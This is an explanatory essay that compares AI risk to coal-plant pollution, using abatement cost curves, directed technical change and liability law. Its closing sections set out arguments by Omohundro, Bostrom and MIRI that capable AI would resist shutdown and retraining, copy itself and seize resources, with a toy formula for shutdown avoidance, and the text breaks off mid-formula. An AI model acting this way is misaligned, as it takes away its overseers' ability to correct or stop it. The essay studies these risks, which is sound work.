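# By-product externalities and inseparable risks: whether AI's dangers can be removed without removing its benefits

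## What makes a harm separable from a technology's benefit

A coal-fired power station releases sulphur dioxide (SO2), which irritates the lungs and makes rain acid, and carbon dioxide (CO2), which warms the climate. Economists call such harms externalities, which are costs of an activity that fall on people other than those who decide on it. Engineers can remove nearly all the SO2 while the plant keeps making electricity, but the CO2 comes from the reaction that heats the boiler. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree over which gas AI's dangers resemble. Developers can remove a danger that is like the SO2 and keep the product, but if the danger is like the CO2, they have to find another way of supplying what people want from AI or settle for less of it.

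Sulphur is an impurity whose amount varies widely from coal to coal, and the electricity does not depend on it. According to the US Energy Information Administration's *Coal plants without scrubbers account for a majority of U.S. SO2 emissions* (2011), a plant's owner can cut SO2 emissions by buying coal with less sulphur, closing the plant, or fitting a scrubber, which passes the exhaust gas through an alkaline solution. In 2010, American plants with scrubbers produced 58% of the country's coal power and 27% of the SO2. By those figures, plants without scrubbers released nearly four times as much SO2 per unit of electricity, even though plants burning low-sulphur coal had been less likely to fit them.

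Carbon is the fuel, and burning it completely joins each carbon atom to two oxygen atoms, which releases heat and forms CO2. Carbon has an atomic weight of 12 and CO2 a weight of 44, so 12 tonnes of carbon yield 44 tonnes of CO2. EIA's *Why do carbon dioxide emissions weigh more than the fuel* gives the example of subbituminous coal, which is about half carbon. Burning a short ton (2,000 pounds) produces roughly 3,740 pounds of CO2. Purer coal would not help, since it mostly just contains more carbon. *Bad Outputs* (Murty and Russell, 2017) describes how operators can reduce the oxygen in the furnace so that some of the carbon leaves as carbon monoxide instead, but the total amount of carbon stays the same. Equipment can in principle capture CO2 at the chimney, but the reaction still produces it, and nearly two tons of gas must be stored for every ton of coal.

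National records show the difference. The National Mining Association, the US industry's trade body, compiled government data in *Coal-Based Power* (2025). Its figures show that US coal generation fell by 59% between 2013 and 2024. SO2 fell by 81%, so coal plants emitted less than half as much SO2 per unit of power in 2024 as in 2013. CO2 fell by 56%, slightly less than generation did, and the ratio of CO2 to coal burned was the same in both years. The coal's weight and carbon content are enough to calculate CO2, as EIA does in its example, but calculating SO2 also requires knowing whether the plant has a scrubber.

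Hardly anyone wants to burn carbon for its own sake. Households pay for heat, light and transport, which wind and sunlight can also supply, at a cost that has fallen a long way. CO2 is therefore separable from heat, light and transport, even though it is inseparable from burning carbon. A by-product is an unwanted output that the buyer of a good or service does not need, so whether a harm counts as one depends on how people describe the good. CO2 is a by-product if the good is electricity, which can be made in other ways, but not if the good is the burning of coal, as a mining town might see it.

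Baumgärtner (2000) argues in *Ambivalent joint production and the natural environment* that whether an output is desired depends on the context of production, and that studying the substance alone can't settle the question. For example, refiners first got petrol as a leftover from making kerosene (Economics Help, *Joint Supply*). After the petrol engine arrived, buyers wanted petrol more than kerosene.

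### Joint products

Economists had a theory of paired outputs long before they had one of pollution. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall defined joint products as things that "cannot easily be produced separately" because they share an origin, such as beef and hides, or wheat and straw. Some joint products come in fixed proportions. In Marshall's simplified example, a bullock yields set amounts of meat and leather, so a farmer who wants to produce less leather must also produce less meat. Producers can vary the proportions of other joint products. Marshall thought that if straw lost its value, wheat farmers would try harder to grow more ear and less stalk. English sheep breeders had already done something similar. After cheap foreign wool came in, they bred their sheep to put on a lot of meat early and accepted somewhat worse wool.

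He also noticed that nobody bothers to change the proportions of the two products when one is worth nothing and costs nothing to get rid of. The owner of a power station with an unregulated chimney is in that position, because the smoke harms the neighbours and the owner pays nothing for it. Murty and Russell expect such an owner to do no scrubbing, since scrubbing reduces profit. If nobody ever had a reason to separate a technology's harm from its benefit, the fact that the two have always occurred together is weak evidence that they must.

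Some joint production is unavoidable, however. Baumgärtner, Dyckhoff and colleagues (2001) derive this from thermodynamics in *The concept of joint production and ecological economics*. Matter that enters a process has to leave it in some form, so a process that takes in physical materials usually yields something besides the intended product.

Murty and Russell build these ideas into a small model, which extends the one that Murty, Russell and Levkoff (2012), in *On modeling pollution-generating technologies*, had proposed. The model keeps what engineers design apart from what nature imposes. Let *x* be the coal that a plant burns, *k* its other inputs to generation (labour and capital), *y* the electricity and *z* the emission. Let *s* be the labour, capital and lime that the owner gives to a scrubber. When everything runs efficiently,

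*y* = *f*(*x*, *k*)

*z* = *g*(*x*) − *a*(*s*)

The function *f* describes the plant, and *g* describes the chemistry. For a given amount of coal, *g* has a single minimum value, whatever the owner prefers. The term *a*(*s*) is what the scrubber removes, and the labour and capital in *s* come out of the same budget as *k*.

Abatement means any action that reduces a harm. The owner can clean by raising *s*, substitute by using more *k* and less coal, or make less electricity. With substitution, a small increase d*k* lets the plant burn (*f*ₖ/*f*ₓ)d*k* less coal and still make as much electricity, where *f*ₖ and *f*ₓ are the extra output per additional unit of *k* and coal. The emission falls by *g*′(*x*) times that reduction in coal. A harm is separable if cleaning or substitution can reduce it while the benefit people want stays roughly the same. A risk is inseparable if it falls only when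 the valued capability, or its use, falls too.

The scrubber is the main means of separating SO2 from a coal plant's electricity. At a plant that captures no CO2, *a* is zero, so separating CO2 depends entirely on the ratio *f*ₖ/*f*ₓ, which measures how well other inputs can replace coal. That ratio is small within a single coal plant, because a better boiler saves some coal but labour can't replace it as fuel. The ratio is much larger across a whole electricity system, where the other inputs can include wind turbines.

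### The mechanism, the service and the use

The coal plant already contains two distinct places where people can separate harm from benefit, and a third comes into view with other technologies.

A harm is separable at the level of the mechanism if the process that yields the benefit can keep running without producing the harm. Scrubbers and low-sulphur coal achieve this kind of separation. For AI, the question is whether developers can remove a dangerous ability or tendency from a model and leave the valued ones intact. A model is the trained system, such as a large language model, which learns from huge quantities of text to produce writing and computer code.

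Software security shows why it is not obvious whether a harm can be separated from a technology's benefit. General-purpose AI systems, which can do a wide range of tasks, can find weaknesses in software and write code that exploits them, and criminal groups already use them in attacks, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. But programmers have to find a flaw before they can repair it, just as attackers have to find it before they can exploit it. The ability to find flaws is therefore dual-use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, as nuclear fission can.

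A harm is separable at the level of the service if there is a clean substitute, meaning a different way to supply the same service without the harm. Marshall expressed the general idea in his principle of substitution, by which producers can often meet one demand in several ways. For AI, the question is whether some other kind of system could do the tasks people pay for. A hospital that wants help reading scans does not need a system that can write malicious software. But a company that wants to hand over a month of its programmers' work may need nearly the full range of a general model's abilities, including those that could cause harm.

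At this level more than any other, whether a harm looks separable depends on how people describe the benefit, so it is easy to win the argument by definition. If the benefit of AI is a machine able to do whatever a capable person can do, then every harm that a capable person could do comes with it, and no experiment could show otherwise. Almost any danger looks separable to someone who describes the benefit as a list of narrow chores. A fairer description starts from what buyers would miss if it were gone, which is partly an empirical question whose answer changes as the systems do.

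Separation at the level of use means controlling who gets a product and what they use it for, without changing the product itself. This does not work for coal's CO2 emissions, because a tonne of CO2 causes the same warming regardless of who uses the electricity. Petrol that fuels an ambulance can also be used to burn down a house, but the law can punish arson without restricting the ambulance's use of petrol. Murty and Russell note that their basic model does not apply where the output, rather than an input, generates the harm, and arson is a harm of that kind.

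Whether controlling who uses an AI model, and for what, can separate its harms from its benefits depends a good deal on the kind of harm. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Misalignment is a system pursuing aims, or acting in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. Checking who the customers are and what they ask for can reduce misuse, but it does much less about misalignment, because the customer may be honest and the request ordinary.

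A harm can be inseparable from a technology's benefit at one level and separable at another. Burning fuel emits CO2, so the harm is inseparable at the level of the mechanism, but it is separable at the level of the service, which can be provided without burning fuel. The risk of arson is also inseparable at the level of the mechanism, since petrol that didn't burn couldn't power an ambulance, and the law handles it mostly at the level of use. Calling a risk inseparable is therefore incomplete without specifying the level.

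### A matter of degree

Murty and Russell discuss two simpler economic models of pollution that sit at opposite extremes. In one, a firm can cut its emissions by any amount without reducing output. In the other, which Rolf Färe and colleagues introduced in 1986, emissions can fall only in proportion to output, and zero emissions means zero output. Murty and Russell reject both as general accounts. Cutting emissions takes away some output, but abatement could in theory bring net emissions to zero while the plant still produces. Most real cases in AI probably also lie between these extremes, though people can easily describe AI as if it fit one or the other.

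Scrubbers remove between 50% and 98% of the sulphur dioxide in a plant's exhaust, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Air Pollution Control Technology Fact Sheet* (2003). Wet scrubbers remove more than 90% and dry ones typically less than 80%, though newer dry designs remove around 90%. Lime turns the sulphur into gypsum, which the plant may sell or may have to dispose of.

How separable a harm is also changes as engineers learn. Scale built up on the packing material in older scrubber towers. The trade journal Power Magazine describes a plant where scale fused sections of the packing together and forced the unit to run below full output, so cleaning the gas meant giving up some electricity. With better spray nozzles, towers now remove 98% to 99% of the SO2 without packing. According to EIA figures reported by the trade site GlobalSpec, SO2 emissions per megawatt-hour of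 American coal power fell from 14.6 pounds in 1997 to 2.4 pounds in 2017, mainly because plants had to comply with the Clean Air Act.

Plant owners do not always use the pollution controls available to them. NRDC's *Coal Pollution Spikes After Trump’s Free Pass to Pollute* reports that SO2 from US coal plants rose by 18% in 2025, and the amount per megawatt-hour by about 7%. NRDC, an environmental group that campaigns against the current loosening of federal rules, blames that loosening for the rise. However much the looser rules contributed, the scrubbers that remove SO2 were still available. CO2 also rose, for the simpler reason that plants burned more coal. Utility Dive reported that generation from coal grew by 13%, and coal's CO2 emissions rose by 78 million tonnes.

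Whether a harm is separable is harder to judge for AI than for coal. Burning 12 grams of carbon completely always produces 44 grams of carbon dioxide, so engineers know which part of the problem no research will change. Nobody has found a comparable law for AI. A claim that some danger is inseparable from a model's usefulness has to rest either on an argument about what the useful ability consists of, or on a record of methods that have failed so far, and such a record can go out of date within a year. A method that does separate the danger from the usefulness in one model may also stop working in a more capable one.

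Four views of AI risk differ on these points. One is that the danger is the capability itself, so whatever enables a system to do valuable work also enables it to do harm. Another is that the danger is a defect, like the sulphur in coal, that better engineering can remove. Some researchers hold that people can get most of what they want from AI built without the dangerous part. Others would keep the abilities intact and separate the harm at the point of use, by controlling who can do what with them.

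## How abatement cost curves change without a clean substitute

These views differ partly on how much it costs to make AI a little safer and how quickly that cost rises with each further improvement. Economists who study pollution approach such questions with a marginal abatement cost curve, which shows the cost of each further unit of harm reduction, starting with the cheapest.

An analyst builds an abatement cost curve for greenhouse gases by listing ways of cutting emissions and choosing the reference technology that each would replace. An option's cost per tonne is its extra lifetime cost over the reference technology, divided by the tonnes of CO2 it avoids. If a wind farm's electricity cost $10 more per megawatt-hour (MWh) than that of a coal plant emitting one tonne per MWh, replacing the coal would cost $10 a tonne. The analyst draws each option as a bar, with the cost per tonne as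 its height and the tonnes it could avoid as its width, and arranges the bars from lowest cost to highest. Some bars lie below zero because the cleaner option also saves money. The combined width of the bars up to $50 a tonne shows how far emissions could fall at that cost or less, and the area of those bars is the total cost.

The IPCC, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, estimated in 2022 that options costing $100 or less per tonne could cut the world's emissions in 2030 by at least half of their 2019 level. Options below $20 a tonne made up more than half of that potential, with large contributions from solar and wind power, energy efficiency, the protection of natural ecosystems and cuts in methane.

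The estimate has known weaknesses. The IPCC assessed each option separately and warned that the potentials cannot necessarily be added together, since a solar farm and an insulation scheme might both get credit for closing the same coal plant. The IPCC also left out the cost of fitting variable wind and solar power into the grid, which it expected to be modest until 2030. Most of its cost data came from studies published between 2015 and 2020, so the prices are old.

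### What clean energy costs now

The International Renewable Energy Agency tracks the levelised cost of electricity, which is a plant's lifetime cost divided by its lifetime output. Its report *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) puts the world average for new plants at $33 per MWh for onshore wind, $44 for solar and $78 for offshore wind. Solar's cost has fallen by 89% since 2010 and onshore wind's by 71%. More than 90% of the large renewable capacity that came into service in 2025 was cheaper than the cheapest new fossil alternative.

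But solar panels produce nothing at night, so fully replacing a coal plant costs more than $44. Batteries have closed much of the gap. A large four-hour battery cost about $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2025, nearly 30% less than a year earlier and about 95% less than in 2010. At good sites, solar panels with enough batteries to supply power 95% of the time now cost less than $85 per MWh, down from more than $100 in 2020.

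pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026) gives a range of $54 to $82 for such systems in sunny regions, against $70 to $85 for new coal plants in China. If a coal plant emits one tonne of CO2 per MWh, the ends of those ranges imply that replacing it costs somewhere between minus $31 and plus $12 a tonne. These are figures for the best sites, from an agency whose purpose is to promote renewable energy. Gas is also harder to beat in some places than in others. Dardour and colleagues put new gas power near $100 per MWh in Italy, Germany and Japan but at only $50 to $60 where gas is cheap. They expect renewable costs to keep falling until 2035, though more slowly than before.

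A clean substitute caps the abatement cost curve. People use less only until avoiding another tonne that way would cost more than the extra price of the clean supply. Then they switch, and the curve runs flat from there. Without a substitute, people who want to cut emissions from electricity have to use less of it. They can start by turning off lights in empty rooms, at almost no loss, but eventually they have to cut power to refrigerators and hospitals. Each cut takes away something people value more than the last, so the curve keeps rising.

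The cost of cutting carbon emissions has a second cap, because machines can take CO2 back out of the air. The IPCC put the cost of doing this at $100 to $300 a tonne, which in principle limits what anyone needs to pay to offset emissions from sources such as aircraft. Some AI harms can be undone in a similar way, as when a company resets stolen passwords, but others, such as deaths, cannot.

### A worked example

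A hypothetical example shows how much difference the cap makes. Let *q* be the amount of AI people use, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the amount they would choose if nobody charged them for the risk. The benefit, after ordinary running costs, is 100(2*q* − *q*²), so full use is worth 100 and the first uses are worth far more than the last. Use also creates 4*q* units of inseparable risk.

If there is no substitute, people can remove risk only by cutting use. Removing *r* units means reducing *q* to 1 − *r*/4, and the benefit they lose is

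100 − 100(2*q* − *q*²) = 100(1 − *q*)² = 6.25*r*²

Removing 1 unit costs 6.25, removing 2 costs 25, removing 3 costs 56.25, and removing all 4 costs 100, the technology's entire value. The marginal cost is 12.5*r*, where *r* is the number of units removed, so it rises in a straight line from 0 to 50.

If a clean substitute is available at an extra 30 per unit of service, removing all the risk costs 27.75 in total. At usage level *q*, additional service is worth 200(1 − *q*) per unit to users. That value falls below 30 once *q* passes 0.85, so the least valuable 15% of use is not worth supplying cleanly. Dropping it costs 100 × 0.15², or 2.25, and switching the remaining 85% to the substitute costs 0.85 × 30, or 25.5.

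Each unit of service that switches removes 4 units of risk at a cost of 30, or 7.5 per unit of risk. The marginal cost rises to 7.5 and stays there.

| Risk removed | Total cost, cutting use only | Marginal cost, cutting use only | Total cost with the substitute | Marginal cost with the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 6.25 | 12.5 | 5.25 | 7.5 |
| 2 units | 25 | 25 | 12.75 | 7.5 |
| 3 units | 56.25 | 37.5 | 20.25 | 7.5 |
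| 4 units | 100 | 50 | 27.75 | 7.5 |

The clean substitute saves only 1 on the first unit of abatement, but 72.25 by the fourth. A society therefore needs the substitute to eliminate the risk, but can manage without it if it wants only slightly safer AI.

A more expensive substitute caps the curve at a higher level. If the extra cost were 100 per unit of service, the curve would flatten at 25. The substitute would not lower the cost of removing the first 2 units, and removing all 4 would cost 75.

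The range of tasks that the substitute can do matters even more. Suppose it still costs an extra 30 but can replace only the less valuable half of AI use. Removing the first 2 units costs 12.75, as before. Removing the rest means giving up the more valuable half with no replacement, which costs another 75 and brings the total to 87.75. The substitute can replace half of AI use but saves only about an eighth of the cost. AI that answers questions but takes no actions of its own is one candidate for a clean substitute, and its value would depend heavily on whether it could do the tasks that matter most to buyers.

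Most real systems also have some risk that developers can remove cheaply. Suppose the AI adds 2 more units of risk, regardless of how much people use it, because its developer stores customers' data carelessly, and fixing this costs 1 per unit. This separable risk goes at the left of the curve. (Strictly, cutting the least valuable 2% of use comes first, because it costs even less per unit of risk.) The total risk is now 6 units. Removing the first third costs about 2, and removing all of it costs 102 without the substitute or 29.75 with it.

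Someone who had seen only the first 2 units removed could not tell which of those totals to expect. We therefore learn little about whether the remaining risk is separable from the fact that developers have made a model much safer at little cost. The change in cost after the easy repairs would be better evidence.

### Directed technical change

The example fixes the substitute's extra cost at 30, but research can lower such costs, as it did for solar panels. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, built a model of what makes researchers improve the clean technology or the dirty one. In their model the economy makes a single final good, *Y*, from a clean input *Y*c and a dirty input *Y*d:

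*Y* = (*Y*c^((ε−1)/ε) + *Y*d^((ε−1)/ε))^(ε/(ε−1))

Here ε is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The two inputs are substitutes if ε is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Producing the dirty input damages the environment, which regenerates but never recovers if its quality reaches zero. The paper calls that outcome an environmental disaster.

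Scientists in the model choose the sector where research is most profitable. Research is more profitable where the technology is already good, because new work builds on old, where the market is large, and where the input sells for a high price. High prices favour the backward sector, but when the inputs are substitutes, the other two effects outweigh this one and research goes to whichever sector is ahead. If the dirty sector starts far enough ahead, it gets all the research, dirty production grows without limit, and disaster follows unless a government intervenes.

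How long the government must intervene depends on ε, the elasticity of substitution between the clean and dirty inputs. Acemoglu and colleagues call the inputs strong substitutes if ε is at least 1/(1 − α), where α is the share of each input's revenue that pays for machines. This threshold is 1.5 when α is one third. If the inputs are strong substitutes, a temporary subsidy for clean research is enough, provided the environment starts in good enough condition. Once clean technology has moved ahead, scientists keep working on it without the subsidy, and production of the dirty input stops growing.

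Weak substitutes have an ε between 1 and that threshold. The subsidy can still move all research to the clean sector, but a richer economy keeps demanding more of the dirty input, so avoiding disaster requires permanent regulation. With α at one third, ε at 1.25 and clean technology improving by 2% a year, the paper's formula implies that dirty production grows by about 0.3% a year indefinitely. With ε at 3, it would shrink by about 2% a year.

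If clean and dirty inputs are complements, long-run growth requires more of both. A research subsidy then changes nothing in the long run, and the only way to avoid disaster is to end growth.

If safer AI systems were strong substitutes for risky ones, they would win customers without further help once they were good enough, so governments could fund research into them for some years and then stop. If they were weak substitutes, they would take over much of the work, but demand for risky systems would keep growing and limits on those systems would have to be permanent. Safe and risky systems might instead be complements if safe, specialised tools were most useful when run by a capable general system that was itself risky. Every improvement in the tools would then raise demand for the risky system, and avoiding disaster would require halting the growth that depends on it.

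Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between riskier and safer AI systems. An estimate would need data on how customers moved between at least two kinds of system that differed in risk as their relative prices changed. "The Environment and Directed Technical Change" suggests what to look for in its discussion of energy. It expects a high elasticity where a cleaner source can provide the same service, as renewable energy can if people are able to store and transport it, and a low one where the "clean alternative" is to consume less energy permanently. Using less AI would be an alternative of the second kind.

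The condition about storage also suggests that the elasticity can change. The model treats ε as fixed, but a solar panel with a cheap battery replaces coal much more fully than a panel alone. Research that widened the range of tasks a safer AI system could do might also raise the elasticity, even if the system's price did not fall.

Delay makes the switch to clean technology more expensive. One measure of the cost of intervening is how long the economy then takes to reach the output it would otherwise have reached in one period. That time grows with the gap between dirty and clean technology. It grows faster when the two are easier to substitute, because an economy that can easily choose between them relies mostly on the better one and gains little from early progress in the other. So even people who are optimistic about safer kinds of AI have a reason to want research on them early, before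 general-purpose systems pull further ahead.

The model assumes that each unit of dirty production does the same harm however good the machines become, so better dirty machines do more damage only by increasing dirty production. This assumption fits AI badly, because a more capable system may be more dangerous each time someone uses it. If so, risk could rise even while risky systems lost market share, and the conditions for a temporary policy to work would be stricter than those for energy.

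### Taxes and liability

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the best climate policy combines a carbon tax with support for clean research, because a tax high enough to redirect research by itself would distort the economy too much. The tax also has to fall on emissions rather than electricity, so that a power company can reduce its tax by cleaning its exhaust or changing its fuel, as well as by generating less. Under an electricity tax, only generating less would reduce the bill, so a plant with a scrubber would pay as much as one without.

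*A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry is Not a Tax on Pollution* (Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf, 2000) compares a tax on output with a tax on emissions in a model of a whole economy. With parameters the researchers considered plausible and no tax in place at the start, the output tax raised welfare less than half as much as the emissions tax. Governments nonetheless seem to prefer the less targeted kind. Fullerton and colleagues reviewed actual policies and found few if any true taxes on pollution, and mostly taxes on some input or output correlated with it.

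A tax on an inseparable harm has the same effect as a tax on the activity that produces it. In Murty and colleagues' model, a plant's emissions are tied to its output if it can neither clean its exhaust nor replace its fuel. In the worked example without a substitute, a tax of 8 per unit of risk is the same as a tax of 32 per unit of use. Either one reduces use to 0.84 and risk to 3.36 units.

With the substitute available, the two taxes have very different effects. Under a tax of 8 per unit of risk, the risky system costs an extra 32 and the clean one an extra 30, so everybody switches, use settles at 0.85 and the risk disappears. A tax of 32 on all AI use gives nobody a reason to switch, so use falls to 0.84 and 3.36 units of risk remain. A regulator who isn't sure whether a clean substitute will appear should therefore prefer to tax the risk itself, if they can measure it. Taxing computing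 power or the number of users is easier, but it would also penalise a developer who found a safer way to provide the service.

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, drew a related distinction in liability law between how much care people take in an activity and how much of it they do. Under a negligence rule, someone who causes an accident pays only if they took less care than the court requires. Careful drivers therefore don't pay for the pedestrians they injure, so they ignore that harm when deciding how far to drive, and they drive too much. Under strict liability, drivers pay for every injury they cause, so they take care and also skip trips that are not worth the expected harm. Taxi firms would pass the cost on in their fares, and people would take fewer taxis.

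Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the algebra. Let *x* be spending on care each time someone does the activity, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, *h* the harm it would do, *z* the amount of the activity and *b*(*z*) the benefit from it. Society does best by maximising

*b*(*z*) − *z*(*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*)

Strict liability and negligence both lead people to take the best level of care, *x*\*. Strict liability also makes them stop expanding an activity when another unit of it is worth *x*\* + *p*(*x*\*)*h*, its full cost to society. Under negligence, they continue until another unit is worth only *x*\*. This excess activity matters more when *p*(*x*\*)*h*, the expected harm that remains after people have taken all reasonable care, is larger.

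For AI, inseparable risk would be part of that remainder. Care can deal with separable harm, so a negligence rule gives developers good reason to fix careless storage of customers' data, but no reason to sell less of a system that is dangerous even when they have done everything a court could ask. If each unit of inseparable risk in the worked example did harm worth 10, a careful developer under negligence would pay nothing and use would stay at 1. Under strict liability, the developer would owe 40 for each unit of use. Use would fall to 0.8 without a substitute. If there were a substitute, the developer would switch to it, since 30 is less than 40. Under negligence, the developer would make the same switch only if a court ruled that due care requires using the substitute.

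Shavell's case for strict liability is strongest when the victims are strangers to the seller. Customers who understand the risk a product poses to them buy less of it, whatever the liability rule. A firm that knows an AI system sometimes deletes files can consider that before buying it, but the people whose hospital is attacked with the system's help have no say in the purchase.

Strict liability for AI faces two obstacles. First, courts generally impose it only on activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, which would exclude a system that millions of people use every day. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts are wrong to require that the activity be uncommon. Second, a defendant can't pay more than it owns. If a harm exceeded the developer's entire wealth, the developer would pay for only part of it, and so would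 still do too much of the risky activity.

### The missing unit

A tonne of CO2 does the same damage to the climate whatever its source, and scientists can convert methane and other gases into an equivalent amount of CO2, so the IPCC can put forests, wind farms and leaking gas pipes on one axis. AI risk has no agreed unit. An analyst could count successful cyberattacks, expected deaths or expected financial losses, and economists who model growth and extinction use the probability that humanity dies out. Each choice leaves out harms that others care about, and the probability of extinction depends on an event that nobody can observe repeatedly.

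The vertical axis, which shows cost, is easier to measure. Researchers can often measure the alignment tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance of a safe system compared with an unsafe one. For example, they can report that a safeguard makes a model slower or worse at programming. But to place the safeguard on a curve, they would have to divide that cost by the amount of risk it removes. Researchers have not measured that amount, which belongs on the horizontal axis, so two experts who agreed on every cost could still rank the same safeguards in opposite orders.

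Even with a unit for measuring risk reduction, the reductions from separate safeguards might not sum. If a filter stops 90 of every 100 attacks, 10 get past it. A second, equally good filter would stop 9 of those 10 if the two fail independently, but none if whatever defeats one also defeats the other. The IPCC faces a milder version of this problem when mitigation options overlap, but AI safeguards also face people looking for attacks that get past all of them.

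The worked example also assumes that every use of AI carries the same risk, and that risk falls steadily as use does. If a single stolen copy of a model were enough to cause a disaster, halving its ordinary use might remove little risk. If only a few uses were dangerous, people could remove the danger without giving up much benefit, even without a substitute. Eliminating all 4 units of risk would mean giving up a benefit of 1 if they came from the least valuable tenth of use, or 19 if they came from the most valuable tenth, which is still much less than 100.

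## The view that the danger is the capability itself

An AI system that could cure diseases or run a company might be dangerous because of the same abilities that let it do those things. The best-known proponents of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that the same internal machinery would make a superhuman AI both useful and dangerous. On this account, developers will find no separate "badness" circuits to remove, because people might call the AI's behaviour power-seeking in one setting and "good hustle" in another.

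Three arguments support the view. They concern different dangers, and any of them could fail without the others.

### Skill serves any end

The simplest argument is mainly about misuse.

1. AI is valuable because it can work out which actions will bring about a result.
2. That ability works equally well whether the result is good or bad.
3. Therefore a system that can bring about good results can also bring about bad ones that take the same skills.

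In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) takes intelligence to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He argues that such skill can serve almost any goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky and Soares also define intelligence by what it does. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*, they compare it to an engine, which is anything that turns other energy into motion, whatever its parts. The comparison also fits Bostrom's thesis, since an engine can power an ambulance or a getaway car.

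Some AI company leaders describe their products in similar terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) lists what he thinks it could produce, from words and videos to biological agents and weapons. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon of MIRI argues for the potential benefits. He says almost all the greatest improvements in human welfare came from people applying their intelligence to problems, so a much more intelligent machine that people could steer might bring abundance.

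This argument does not fully support its proponents' conclusion. A system that designs batteries does not need virology, so a system can be valuable without having every harmful skill.

### Why generality matters

A developer could therefore try to leave the harmful skills out. Yudkowsky and Soares judge how general a system is by how much it can learn, rather than how much it knows. By that measure, leaving a skill out of a very general system achieves little, because the system could learn it. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the same website, they imagine two people who have just moved to a town. Alice memorises her route to each place she needs. Beth studies a map, so she can also drive to places she has never been. If Alice forgot the way to the hardware store, she would be stuck, but Beth could work it out from the streets she still remembered.

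Buyers want something like Beth. A company that gives a model its private software to repair is paying for an ability to learn unfamiliar things, and the model could use that same ability to learn a skill the developer left out. On this argument, leaving the skill out protects people only until the system has a reason to learn it and the materials to learn it from.

The materials may be hard to get. Beth can't find a route through a district missing from her map, and a model may be unable to deduce an unpublished laboratory result. Some skills also take practice with equipment. Leaving a skill out could still cause a delay, even with a fast learner.

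How much time developers gain by withholding a skill depends on whether generality comes in degrees. The online essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* puts the inseparability claim very bluntly: "Can't have a genius engineer who isn't also a genius schemer". That claim rests on the belief that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. They point out that the chess computer Deep Blue could play only chess, while the algorithms behind AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, could also master chess and Atari games. Even those algorithms couldn't fetch milk from a shop. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. If it does come in degrees, some systems might learn well enough to be valuable but not well enough to replace a skill that their developers withheld.

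### Instrumental convergence

The arguments so far explain how a system could do harm, and an older one explains why it might do so when nobody has asked it to. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if someone switches it off, so if it can foresee this, it has a reason to stop them. For the same reason, it would copy itself to other machines and take resources. Omohundro claims in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have such tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted".

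Bostrom turned the idea into his instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An agent doesn't need an urge to pursue these aims. Bostrom notes that people fill out their tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody says they have a drive to do it.

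Agents with different goals would nearly all need resources, and even a modest goal may not limit how much an agent uses. In Bostrom's example, an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check that there really were 32, if it had no better use for them. On the *Instrumental Convergence* page of their site, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the danger comes from indifference to people rather than malice.

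MIRI connects this to what customers pay for, which turns it into an argument for inseparability.

1. Buyers want systems that finish long tasks even when events upset the plan.
2. Such a system has to be good at getting round obstacles, and has to keep trying.
3. Shutdown, retraining and a lack of resources are obstacles to almost any task.
4. Therefore what makes the system useful also leads it to avoid shutdown and retraining and to gather resources, unless its goals weigh against doing so.

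MIRI argues that if an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person standing in the way is an obstacle in the same sense as a wall. The AI doesn't need feelings for this to be true. The chess program Stockfish presumably has no feelings, yet it changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it.

MIRI accepts that relentless pursuit of a goal is good if the goal is good, and it expects that safe designs are possible in principle. It doubts that anyone can reliably give a system the right goal with today's methods, and thinks that learning how could take several generations of researchers. Omohundro's qualification "unless explicitly counteracted" also leaves room for a solution. These writers claim that nobody knows how to separate usefulness from misalignment, and that developers are close to building systems for which this will matter. They do not claim that the two are inseparable in the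 way that burning carbon and producing carbon dioxide are.

Bostrom also acknowledges that an agent may not find it worthwhile to gather resources if doing so would itself use a lot of resources, or if it faces rivals of similar power. His most alarming conclusions concern a superintelligence without serious rivals, and they apply less clearly to a model that runs on a company's servers alongside many other models.

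### What the formal results assume

Mathematicians can make the phrase "almost any goal" exact, but only by assuming something about how goals are distributed. Suppose an agent can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or can stay on and bring about any one of *n* others. Suppose also that the agent's goal gives each outcome a value, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the *n* + 1 outcomes is then equally likely to be the best, so the probability that the agent does better by staying on is

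*n*/(*n* + 1)

If *n* is 9, then 90% of goals favour avoiding shutdown. But if training makes shutdown *w* times as likely as any other single outcome to be the one the agent values most, the probability that the agent favours avoiding shutdown becomes *n*/(*n* + *w*), which is 10% when *w* is 81.

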